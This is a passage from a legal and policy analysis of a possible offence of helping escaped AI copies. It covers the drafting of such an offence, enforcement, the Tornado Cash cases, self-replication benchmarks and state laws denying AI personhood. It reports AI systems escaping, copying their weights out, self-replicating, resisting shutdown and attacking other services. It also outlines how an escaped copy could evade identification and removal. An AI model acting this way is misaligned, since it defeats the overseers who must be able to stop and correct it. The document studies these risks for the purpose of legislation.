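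Federal law on images of child sexual abuse offers a better model. It gives a defence to a person who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A similar rule could protect anyone who finds an escaped copy of an AI system and promptly isolates or reports it. The rule should allow the finder to keep the weights, because investigators will want them, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve them after a shutdown order.

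Longer research needs its own exception. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to protect independent AI safety researchers, mainly so that they can look for flaws in companies' models and disclose them. A researcher who runs an escaped copy in a sealed laboratory does similar work. The exception should depend on how she contains the copy and whether she has reported it, not on her employer, since many of the people who hunted agents in September had no employer. A sympathiser could falsely claim that her spare room is a laboratory, but requiring researchers to report to the authorities before continuing their work would expose most such claims.

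### Penalties

Harbouring a fugitive carries up to one year in prison, or five if the warrant is for a felony or the fugitive already has a conviction. Harbouring a migrant carries up to five years, or ten if the defendant did it for money, and more if someone is hurt. Material support for a terrorist organisation carries up to 20 years, or life if someone dies. Sanders and Casar also chose 20 years for their ban on superintelligence. Michigan's HB 4667 would impose a mandatory eight years for developing, possessing or using an AI system to commit a crime, but four for building a platform that other people use for crime, although building the platform seems the more serious offence.

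The fugitive statute is the most sensible starting point because it makes the helper's punishment depend on how serious the underlying case is. A short maximum sentence would suit someone who shelters a copy that has done nothing. A maximum of five years would suit someone who does so for payment or knows that the copy has endangered people. Twenty years would be hard to justify for a person who has hurt nobody and does not want anybody hurt.

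### A narrow draft and a broad draft

These elements can be combined in many ways. The two drafts below illustrate points near opposite ends of the range, and no legislature has considered either.

| Element | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Covered system | One that a court has named in a shutdown order | Any AI system outside its developer's or operator's control |
| Trigger | Notice of the order | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the system's escape |
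| Forbidden acts | Supplying computing power, money or accounts, moving hardware or weights, lying to officials | Providing any property or service, or concealing the system |
| Purpose | To keep the order from taking effect | None required |
| Exceptions | Research, incident response, evidence, prompt reporting | Official permit |
| Longest sentence | One year, or five in serious cases | 20 years |

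Under the narrow draft, the woman with the server commits no crime at first, because no court has made an order. Suppose a judge then orders the copy's shutdown and an FBI agent hands her the order. If she pays the next month's rent to keep the copy running, she is guilty, and she had clear warning. The man who lends the copy his phone number and bank card is guilty on the same terms, and so is the courier who carries its weights across a border. Hawley and Murphy's bill would probably not cover either man.

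Under the broad draft, she is guilty as soon as she starts the server. She could face 20 years for running a program that has harmed no one and that no official has asked her to stop. The draft would also cover a lawyer who advised the copy, or a friend who knew everything and let her use his laptop to pay the bill.

Modal's customer, who left his application open to the internet, would not be guilty under the narrow draft because he had no notice that anything was wrong. He would probably not be guilty under the broad draft either, since he was unaware of the risk. If Modal had e-mailed him twice about odd traffic and he had deleted the messages, a jury might find him reckless or might find him merely careless. If the drafter had used Britain's "reasonable cause to suspect" test, his ignorance would be no defence once he had received and read the warnings.

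The biggest problem with the broad draft is that it covers open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every copy that someone else downloads is outside the developer's control. Read literally, the draft would make it a crime for thousands of hobbyists and companies to run open models with the developer's permission. The obvious fix is to exclude weights that the developer chose to publish.

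But the system itself, rather than the developer, might have published the weights. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke describes a system that escapes this way, so that ordinary people run it because it is useful. It would need no secret helpers, because its hosts would be programmers who had found a good new coding model from a laboratory they had never heard of. Under the repaired broad draft, they would be innocent at first but would become criminals at some uncertain point as the rumours spread. The narrow draft handles them better, because a court could name the model publicly and everyone who learned of the order would have to stop running it. But the order would affect a very large number of people, most of whom had no part in the proceedings, and the judge would need good evidence before making it.

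### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

Congress has previously passed a harbouring law to protect owners' claims. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help recapture people who had escaped from slavery. The Act called them persons "held to service or labor", but the states they had fled classed them as property. Section 7, reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *The Fugitive Slave Act (1850)*, punished anyone who directly or indirectly helped them escape, or who hid them "after notice or knowledge of the fact" that they were fugitives. The penalty was a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. The helper also owed the owner $1,000 in damages for each person lost.

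The modern fugitive statute uses nearly the same words as section 7, including "notice or knowledge" and the purpose of preventing "discovery and arrest". The biggest difference in drafting is that the modern offence requires a warrant. Section 7 applied "with or without process", so a helper could be guilty before any court had examined the owner's claim. At the hearing, the Act barred the fugitive from testifying, and it paid the commissioner $10 for deciding in the claimant's favour but only $5 for finding the proof insufficient.

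Several writers have compared the treatment of AI systems with slavery, though usually in general terms rather than with reference to this Act. Salon (2025) imagines activists campaigning against AI "enslavement" as abolitionists campaigned against slavery. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, has written that people must be able to talk about slavery when they consider what they may owe to AI systems. *'Suicidal Compassion'* (Sibarium 2026), a hostile article about Carlsmith and his colleagues, also quotes his caveat that "I'm not saying AI is slavery". Fortune (2015) instead imagines a judge who uses the old slave codes as a precedent on who is liable when a machine does harm.

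Others reject the comparison. *From Slaves to Synths?* calls it "powerful but perilous", because it risks trivialising what enslaved people won and ignores the difference between feeling and simulating a feeling. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued that robots should be slaves, on the ground that dehumanising is wrong only when the victim is human. *Robot Rights?* (2020) objects even to her use of the word "slaves", because nobody can dehumanise a robot.

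These objections succeed against anyone who treats the two cases as equivalent. Nobody in 1850 needed research to know that an enslaved woman could suffer, and the people who denied her rights had a financial interest in doing so. Whether any AI system can suffer is an open question. The Act therefore cannot show that sheltering an escaped copy is right, but it does show that a harbouring offence is only as just as the claim it enforces, and that legislators can make the offence worse by preventing anyone from testing that claim. Requiring a court hearing before the offence is triggered, with someone free to argue against the order, would avoid the Act's worst procedural features even if the system turns out to be no more than a thing.

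### Whether a legislature should create the offence

Supporters of an offence could begin with insiders. An employee who takes a model's weights out of the company to sell them commits a serious trade secret crime. One who does it for the model's own sake might not, because section 1832 requires an intention to benefit somebody economically. A harbouring law would be an awkward way to fill this gap. The narrow draft would not apply to the employee, because no court would have ordered the shutdown of a model still under its developer's control. Congress could deal with him more directly by making it a crime to remove a closed model's weights without authority, whatever the motive.

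A further aim of the offence is to cut off resources. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that AI systems too weak to seize power would try other strategies, such as copying out their weights and finding somewhere to host themselves. These systems might depend on people willing to rent them a server, whom the threat of prison could deter. Stronger systems would have alternatives. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* suggests that a smarter-than-human system might get refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or run smaller copies on stolen computers. The offence would therefore be least effective against the systems that most worry its supporters, but it would still be worth having because a weak system can do plenty of damage.

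The best argument for the offence is that it would close the accomplice gap, under which a person who knowingly keeps a hacking system running escapes liability because the system is not an offender. Legislators could instead adopt O'Keefe's proposal to impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law and that the woman was its accomplice. But an accomplice must also act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and she regrets the hacking. She would therefore escape liability under O'Keefe's proposal but not under a harbouring offence.

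Even under the narrow draft, she would commit no offence by helping the copy after reading about its first intrusion but before a court makes an order. A legislature could cover that period with a second trigger, making it an offence to keep supplying a system while knowing that it has already broken into someone's computers or seriously hurt someone. The terrorism statute has a similar knowledge requirement, which a supporter of a listed group meets if she knows that the group engages in terrorism, even if she doesn't know that it is listed. The second trigger would depend on a public event that can be checked, and it would not apply to helping the harmless copy.

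Critics can reply that existing law already covers most of this conduct. If the weights belong to a closed model, trade secret law may apply. If federal agents get a warrant to seize the copy and a helper moves it to stop them, she probably violates section 2232 of title 18, which punishes anyone who transfers property to keep the government from taking it. Someone who has notice of a court order against a company and works with the company to defeat the order can be held in contempt. Prosecutors have hardly used these laws in cases involving AI systems. Ballard Spahr (2026) observes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, and a legislature could reasonably wait for a few decisions. But if it waits, the first helper whose conduct falls outside existing law would go free, and a later statute could not apply to what she had already done.

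The narrow draft would add less for closed models than its supporters might hope. It would matter more for open and ownerless systems, which trade secret law cannot protect, and for people who pay a system's bills without handling the system.

The broad draft poses a serious risk of deterring research. The volunteers who searched for agents in September did the public a service, and few of them could afford a lawyer. An exception for research helps only if researchers trust it, and a cautious university will tell them to stop if the statute makes them prove that they qualify. The legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the prosecution to prove that the defendant was not doing research, though this would lead to fewer convictions.

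Officials could also misuse a power to name forbidden systems. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, as saying the AI Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a cyber intrusion quickly. He offers no evidence for the comparison, and nobody has used the power yet. But his worry applies more strongly to a harbouring offence than to a rule about companies. OpenAI has lawyers who would quickly challenge a wrongful order to slow a model down, whereas wrongly listing a small open model may make criminals of people who have no lawyers. An independent judge and an order that expires unless the government renews it would address most of this risk.

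Some people think the whole approach is a mistake. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law will make violent conflict between humans and AI systems more likely, and would presumably expect a harbouring law to add to the risk. *Model Amnesty Project* proposes nearly the opposite of a harbouring offence, an amnesty for escaped models that obey the law and do not get money or computing power by fraud, theft or hacking. The broad draft would make that condition almost impossible to meet, because nobody who knew what the copy was could lawfully sell it anything, and it would have to lie to its suppliers or steal from them. Under the narrow draft, an honest copy could still buy a server until a court decided it was too dangerous to run.

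On balance, the case for the broad draft is weak, because it would punish thousands of people whom nobody wants to punish and frighten the researchers who find escaped systems. The narrow draft, with the extra trigger for known harm, is defensible. But Congress would first have to decide who may order the shutdown of someone else's AI system and on what evidence, and none of the 2026 bills settles either question.

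## Why such an offence would be hard to enforce

If Congress passed the narrow draft and a judge ordered the shutdown of the escaped copy on the woman's rented server, the government would still have to find the copy, show that it is the one the judge named, find the woman, prove that she knew of the order, and stop the copy. An investigation can fail at any of these steps, and it may never begin, because a judge can hardly make an order about a copy nobody has noticed.

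### Noticing and identifying a copy

An AI system on a rented server looks to the cloud provider much like any other customer's program, and a customer who pays on time attracts little attention. The provider can measure how much computing power and network traffic an account uses, but it doesn't normally read what its customers store. Some hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the provider cannot read it.

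Detection can be slow even for a company with strong reasons to look. OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face almost ten weeks after the first note appeared on the agents' message board. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, that agents are already in use without approval inside most organisations, and that directors often don't know. They present this as their understanding and give no figures. If they are even roughly right, investigators would have to pick out one escaped copy among many agents that are merely unapproved.

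Investigators who find a suspicious program must then show that it is the system named in the order. If they can obtain its weights, and nobody has changed them, they can easily do this by computing a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the hash of the developer's file. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and training the model a little further, or compressing it to fit a smaller machine, changes most of the numbers. The developer could still compare the two files statistically, since light retraining moves most numbers only slightly, but a defence lawyer would find that evidence easier to attack than a matching hash. If someone used the copy's answers to train a different model, the new file might not resemble the old one at all.

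A judge could extend the order to every version derived from the named model. That would work well for a closed model, which has few lawful versions outside the developer's control. For an open model, the order would also cover versions that hobbyists had modified, including any that no longer had the dangerous ability.

The judge would also have to decide whether the order covered one running copy or all of them. Hundreds of the agents on July's message board did not join the attack, though some of them may have run on the same weights as agents that did. An order against the model would treat all its copies alike, including any that had not joined, while an order against a single copy would be useless as soon as that copy started another.

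### Finding the helper and proving what she knew

The woman is easy to find because she rented the server in her own name and pays from her own bank account. Once investigators had the server, a subpoena to the provider would identify her. A more careful helper might pay in cryptocurrency, but a blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs, displays every transfer publicly and permanently, as Judge Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). An investigator who matches one address to a person can often trace that person's other payments.

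Prosecutors have won convictions by using forensic evidence to link people to cryptocurrency services. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a federal appeals court in Washington found such evidence sufficiently reliable and upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a service for disguising the origin of bitcoin. But someone who runs a service leaves many more traces than someone who pays an AI system's bill once.

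Proving that the helper knew about the order is simple if an FBI agent handed it to her. If the authorities don't know who she is, they can only publish the order, and must later prove that she saw it. Her conversations with the copy might show that she did, but a jury would have to trust records that the copy could have altered. She could also say she thought the order was about some other system. Someone who shelters a fugitive can compare his face with a wanted poster, but she has no similar way to check which model is on her server, and the copy may have told her it was an open one.

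### Servers in other countries

An American warrant may still work if the copy moves to a data centre in Ireland, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A foreign provider with no American business is harder to reach. The Justice Department would normally have to ask the foreign government for help under a treaty, which can take months, while a copy with a login to another server might move within hours.

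Prosecuting a helper who is abroad would be even harder. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and no country appears to have an offence of helping an AI system. The first country to create one would therefore have trouble getting anyone extradited for it. It would have to rely on other offences, such as trade secret theft or hacking, which have the gaps the new offence was meant to fill.

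### Stopping a copy without losing the evidence

Cutting power to a server erases its working memory, including any record there of what the copy was doing. A cloud provider can often avoid this by pausing the customer's virtual computer and saving its disk and memory. This preserves both the weights and the evidence, but whoever acts first has to know that there is something to preserve. OpenAI's security team did not know, so it wiped the agents' message board in July.

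If the copy is running in several places, stopping one may warn the others. Investigators would want to stop them all at once, so they would have to leave a possibly dangerous system running while they looked for the rest. A short Semafor report on the AI Kill Switch Act says that advanced models can resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have caught models trying all three. These attempts are a reason to plan for resistance, though they are weaker evidence that models can resist than successful attempts would be.

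### The Tornado Cash sanctions

The American government has already tried to stop people from using software that nobody controls. The software, Tornado Cash, is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers uploaded it in 2019 to Ethereum, a blockchain that can store programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments. Smart contracts run automatically when someone sends them money or instructions.

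To move 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, without being traced, a user deposits it in a pool with other people's money and receives a key. The user later uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If enough people use the pool, an observer cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter, remove or control the pools.

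In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, and it revised the listing in November. According to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls and sanctions, OFAC claimed that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million allegedly stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing prohibited any dealings with Tornado Cash's property, which OFAC took to include the pools.

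Six users sued, some of whom had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, for example, had donated to Ukraine's war effort through the service because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users lost in the district court but won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Writing for the court, Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people from it. The court concluded that the pools were not property because nobody could exclude anyone from them.

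The Treasury replied that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. The district court had compared a pool to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, while a pool has nobody behind it to make a contract with. He also rejected the argument that a pool is a service, because it is a tool that people use in providing one and involves no human effort of its own.

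The ruling is narrow, since the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation was an "entity" that the government could sanction. But the opinion also describes how the pools kept running despite the sanctions, and how the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. A win for the Treasury would not have changed this. The sanctions mainly stopped people who were willing to obey them. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the law, but said that only Congress could change the statute.

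The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. It cited the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on evolving technology, according to the law firm Steptoe. It also argued that the delisting left the users with nothing to sue about. The users replied within days that the Treasury could not escape a judgment that way, according to another firm, Paul Hastings. The sanctions on Roman Semenov, a co-founder, stayed in force. OFAC (2025) removed only one of the grounds for listing him. The argument about ownerless property did not help Semenov because he is a person.

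### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged another co-founder, Roman Storm, with three conspiracies (Protos, *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, 2026). The first was to launder money by knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion, the second was to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and the third was to violate sanctions by continuing to operate Tornado Cash after the Treasury had listed it.

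In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Storm of the second conspiracy. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes that count as running a business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jurors could not agree on the other two counts after five days of deliberation.

Storm then asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard arguments in April 2026 but did not rule at the hearing, so even the conviction remained open to challenge. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided counts in October.

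Storm's lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful service that ordinary people use does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. The prosecutors answered that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* also describes a dispute over payments to a cloud service that Tornado Cash used. Prosecutors said they could try the case in New York partly because the cloud service had a bank in Manhattan. The defence said the payments could not count as an act in aid of a conspiracy. A ruling against Storm on this point would be bad for anyone who pays for an AI system's server as part of a criminal plan with other people, but it would matter less to the woman, who has nobody to conspire with.

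### What carries over to AI

The most relevant lesson of *Van Loon* is about drafting. Sanctions law is written for property with a foreign owner. A government that used it against an escaped copy of a Californian company's model would struggle to show a foreign interest in the copy. To let officials list AI systems by name, Congress would have to write a statute that covered the systems themselves, whether or not anyone owned them.

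The point about being unable to unplug the software applies poorly to the copy. Ethereum runs on a large network of independent computers, and no single computer's owner can remove a pool from it, whereas the copy runs on one server, whose owner can switch it off. The provider can also exclude everyone else from that server, so by Willett's test the copy looks much more like property than a pool does. Even an ownerless system could be property in this sense, because whoever took control of its machine could stop it. The law firm BCLP reads the ruling similarly and thinks it would not apply to an organisation that keeps some control over its network.

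Tornado Cash did have helpers of a kind, third parties called relayers. Withdrawing money from a pool required a small fee, and paying it from a known address could reveal who the user was, so relayers would pay it for the user and take a cut. The government could prosecute or sanction relayers, who are at least sometimes identifiable people or companies. But the pools worked without them, so punishing every relayer would have made the mixer less private without closing it. The woman matters more to her copy than a relayer did to a pool, because the copy stops if she stops paying and nobody replaces her.

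She would still be harder to convict than Storm, who helped build his software and, prosecutors say, made money from it. Storm's jury agreed only on the count about running a certain kind of business. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but this is slight evidence that it is easier to convict someone of operating a prohibited service than of helping the criminals who use it. A prosecutor would rather prove that a cloud company ignored an order than what a sympathetic customer intended.

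### Systems that need little human help

An offence of helping autonomous AI systems can limit only what those systems need human help to do. *RepliBench*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how much of the work of self-replication models could do themselves. It divided that work into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups.

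The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. A task counted as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks or to set up copies that lasted. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that the ability could soon emerge with further progress or human assistance.

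The models were tested on separate tasks in controlled conditions, so passing them does not prove that a model could complete the whole sequence while providers and police tried to stop it. The models are also well out of date. Still, a helper offence would do the most good against the kind of system these results describe, one that can do nearly everything itself but needs a person to get it past identity checks.

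Later work suggests that some systems may need no helper. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

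The researchers made important simplifications, including removing some of the security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* adds that the more capable models depended on separate computing infrastructure, so they did not run on the devices they spread to. The researchers call their timeline a rough projection and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect one to spread slowly, doubling over days.

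If such a system did appear, it might run on thousands of television boxes without their owners' knowledge, so none of the owners would be guilty under either draft. Prosecutors might look for whoever released the system, but there would be no knowing helpers for the offence to deter.

The authorities would have to treat a spreading AI system like other malicious software. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had, with a court's permission, deleted Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of American home and office routers. A similar operation could remove an AI system from American devices, but removing it from devices abroad would require foreign help, and any device the operation missed could start the spread again.

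Unlike smaller models, the largest ones for now need hardware that few people have at home. They need space in a data centre, which either a person must rent for them or they must rent or steal themselves.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, while many cloud providers ask for little more than an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have made the rule final. The rule would not have covered the woman if she is American, and she would have passed the check anyway because she gave her real name.

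Identity checks work better against a copy that tries to rent a server by itself. The British tests found that these checks were a real obstacle for the models of early 2025, and Claude Mythos 5 wasted much effort in its hacking exercise trying to get past a request for a telephone number. An AI system that cannot pass a check has to steal someone's identity, break into a machine or find a person willing to pass the check for it. A helper offence deters that person. The two measures are more effective together than separately, though neither does much to prevent theft.

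The privacy objection is serious. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to ask all of them. It then holds identity documents that hackers would want, and July's agents collected passwords and keys wherever they found them. Dissidents and journalists may have good reasons not to tell a hosting company who they are, as Almeida had for hiding his donation. Checks also cost money, and a small provider has fewer customers to share the cost of a compliance department. Some customers would move to a provider in a country without the rule.

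A sensible compromise would be to require checks only for customers who rent enough computing power to run a large model. This would exempt someone hosting a blog but still cover most of the systems that worry people today. The rule would become less useful as small models became more capable.

### Identifying and registering agents

According to Axios, the Stop Rogue AI Act would commission standards that include tamper-proof logs of what agents do. They would help with two of the steps above, because investigators could see what a system had done and jurors could trust the record. But the woman's copy would have no logs unless someone had set them up, and she has no reason to. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. That might improve the agents that businesses buy, but it would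 not affect escaped copies, because no company sells them.

Blycha and colleagues observe that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, with rules that software checks as the system acts. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An escaped copy could not honestly register, so it would find it harder to buy and sell things even if nobody could locate it.

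The woman could evade such a scheme by registering the copy as her own and lying about where it came from, or by letting it use her accounts as though she were typing. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and they leave its empirical testing to future work. The scheme could also intrude on privacy more than cloud checks would. An agent that handles a person's shopping, messages and medical appointments produces a log of much of that person's life, and a rule that gave the authorities access to such logs would expose far more innocent people than helpers. Registration would also burden hobbyists, who would have to file paperwork for a program they may delete the same day.

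### Putting the duty on intermediaries

Legislators could instead put the main duty on companies that AI systems depend on, such as cloud providers and payment firms. A statute could require a provider to suspend an AI system within a day of receiving a court order that names the system, save its memory and weights, and tell the customer why. The government would not need to prove what the customer knew. The provider is also far easier to find than the customer, and it already has the customer's name and the evidence.

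American copyright law has taken a similar approach since 1998. It protects hosts from damages for their users' infringements if, among other things, they promptly remove material after a copyright owner complains. The usual criticism is that hosts remove too much, because keeping a disputed file exposes them to a lawsuit while deleting it carries almost no risk. Cloud providers would have the same incentive to drop a researcher or a small company that ran an unusual model. Requiring a court order rather than a complaint would prevent many mistakes, and customers should be able to challenge a suspension quickly, since a business can fail while its server is offline.

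For household devices, the useful duties are those on manufacturers and internet providers. Britain has banned the sale of most connected consumer devices with easily guessable default passwords since April 2024. According to Qazinform, the Anthropic researchers recommend stronger device security, monitoring for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines. An internet provider could isolate a television box without accusing its owner of anything, though the owner might be annoyed. The rules would do little about insecure boxes already in people's homes, many of which will never receive another update.

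A helper offence would still be useful as a backup to these duties. If a provider suspended the copy under a court order and the woman moved it to a new server the next day, prosecutors would have a named system, a saved copy of its weights for comparison, and good evidence that she knew about the order.

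## Laws and rulings that deny legal personhood to AI

The woman with the server is not the escaped copy's accomplice, because the copy is not a legal person. In most of the United States, this follows from the ordinary meaning of words such as "person" and "whoever", which legislators chose long before AI was a concern. Four states have passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws, and a bill in Ohio would go much further.

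### Four short statutes

The section of the Utah Code headed *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The ban also covers ten other categories, including land, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and astronomical objects. The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines a governmental entity as a court, the Legislature, a local legislative body, or any other state or local body that can make rules or decide cases. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", such as a company. A Utah judge therefore cannot treat an AI system as a human being or as something like a company. The act does not restrict private groups, so a club could elect an AI system as its treasurer,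 but no state court could treat the system as owing the club anything.

It is less clear whether a Utah court could recognise an AI system as having duties but no rights, as O'Keefe proposes, because the definition mentions rights and obligations together. Utah's criminal provision on generative AI, from the same year, also describes AI systems as committing offences. This is consistent with the law on personhood only if "commit" has a looser meaning for software.

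Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The section doesn't define personhood or specify who must not grant it. It is in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, so its clearest effect is probably that nobody can sue in an AI system's name. A second sentence preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other entities that Idaho law already recognised.

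North Dakota instead changed the definition of "person" in its statutes. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines the term as an individual, organisation, government or government body, and excludes artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. An earlier version of the bill was more like Idaho's. It would also have denied personhood to corporations and governments, although a later clause exempted existing ones.

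Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a study of the Idaho and Utah laws, points out that North Dakota's final version does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. It only governs how courts read the word "person". The legislature could later give AI systems a right by passing a statute with its own definition of "person", without changing this one.

Tennessee's bill uses the same method, excluding AI from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee Code, along with algorithms, software, hardware and machines of every kind. The bill originally defined "life" and "natural person" as well, but the Senate replaced all that with the one-sentence exclusion on 6 April 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025).

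### Ohio's broader bill

Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469* (2025), would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and deny that they can have consciousness or self-awareness. It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as an officer, director or manager of a company. An AI system could not own land, intellectual property, digital assets or a bank account. Anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation.

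Those could be three different people. If the escaped copy earned money on the woman's server, the developer could claim the money for having built the copy, and she could claim it for having run the copy. The bill does not rank their claims. It also provides that "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void", which would rule out the suggestion by Leibo and colleagues that courts proceed against an ownerless agent as they do against a ship.

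The bill would also give the woman new duties. It defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". She can switch the copy off whenever she likes, so a court could easily call her its owner. Owners would have to supervise any system that might affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. They would also have to notify the authorities promptly if their system was involved in a death, a significant injury or major damage to property. She can lawfully stay silent now, but under the bill her silence would become a breach once the copy had seriously hurt someone. The bill sets no penalty for that breach.

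### Votes and stalled bills

These measures have mostly passed easily when they reached a final vote. North Dakota's House approved its definition by 85 to 5 and its Senate by 47 to 0. Utah's result was the closest, at 58 to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 in the Senate, where the vote followed party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Tennessee's House voted 93 to 2 and its Senate 26 to 6, and the act became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025)). It took effect on 23 April, according to the law firm Orrick.

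Oklahoma's HB 3546, which resembles Idaho's law, passed the House by 94 to 2 on 23 March 2026, according to PRIA's *HB 3546* (2026), a bill tracker. In April it joined the list of bills awaiting a vote in the full Senate, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May. Its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year" and that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas (HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026)).

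In the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 2286* repeats Utah's list almost word for word, while HB 1769 follows Ohio in declaring AI systems non-sentient. A second House committee had approved a third bill, HB 1746, by early April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Any bill that did not pass before Missouri's regular session ended in May would have to start again.

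Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, reports in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review) that bills in Washington and South Carolina also copy Utah's definitions and list. Both states finished two-year legislative sessions in 2026, so the same applies to them.

Ohio's bill had three committee hearings in autumn 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025)). It was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current General Assembly ends at the end of 2026.

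### Stephen Thaler's machines

No court has granted an AI system legal personhood, according to the law professor Sital Kalantry's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025). American judges have come closest to the question in two cases brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases ruled against him. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that the word there means a human being. It did not need to decide whether DABUS had invented anything.

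Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that, he said, another of his systems had made by itself. He lost again in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that several parts of the Copyright Act make no sense if the author is a machine. Copyright belongs first to the author, so the author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's family can inherit certain rights. The court thus assumed that machines cannot own property, and used that assumption to decide who can be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

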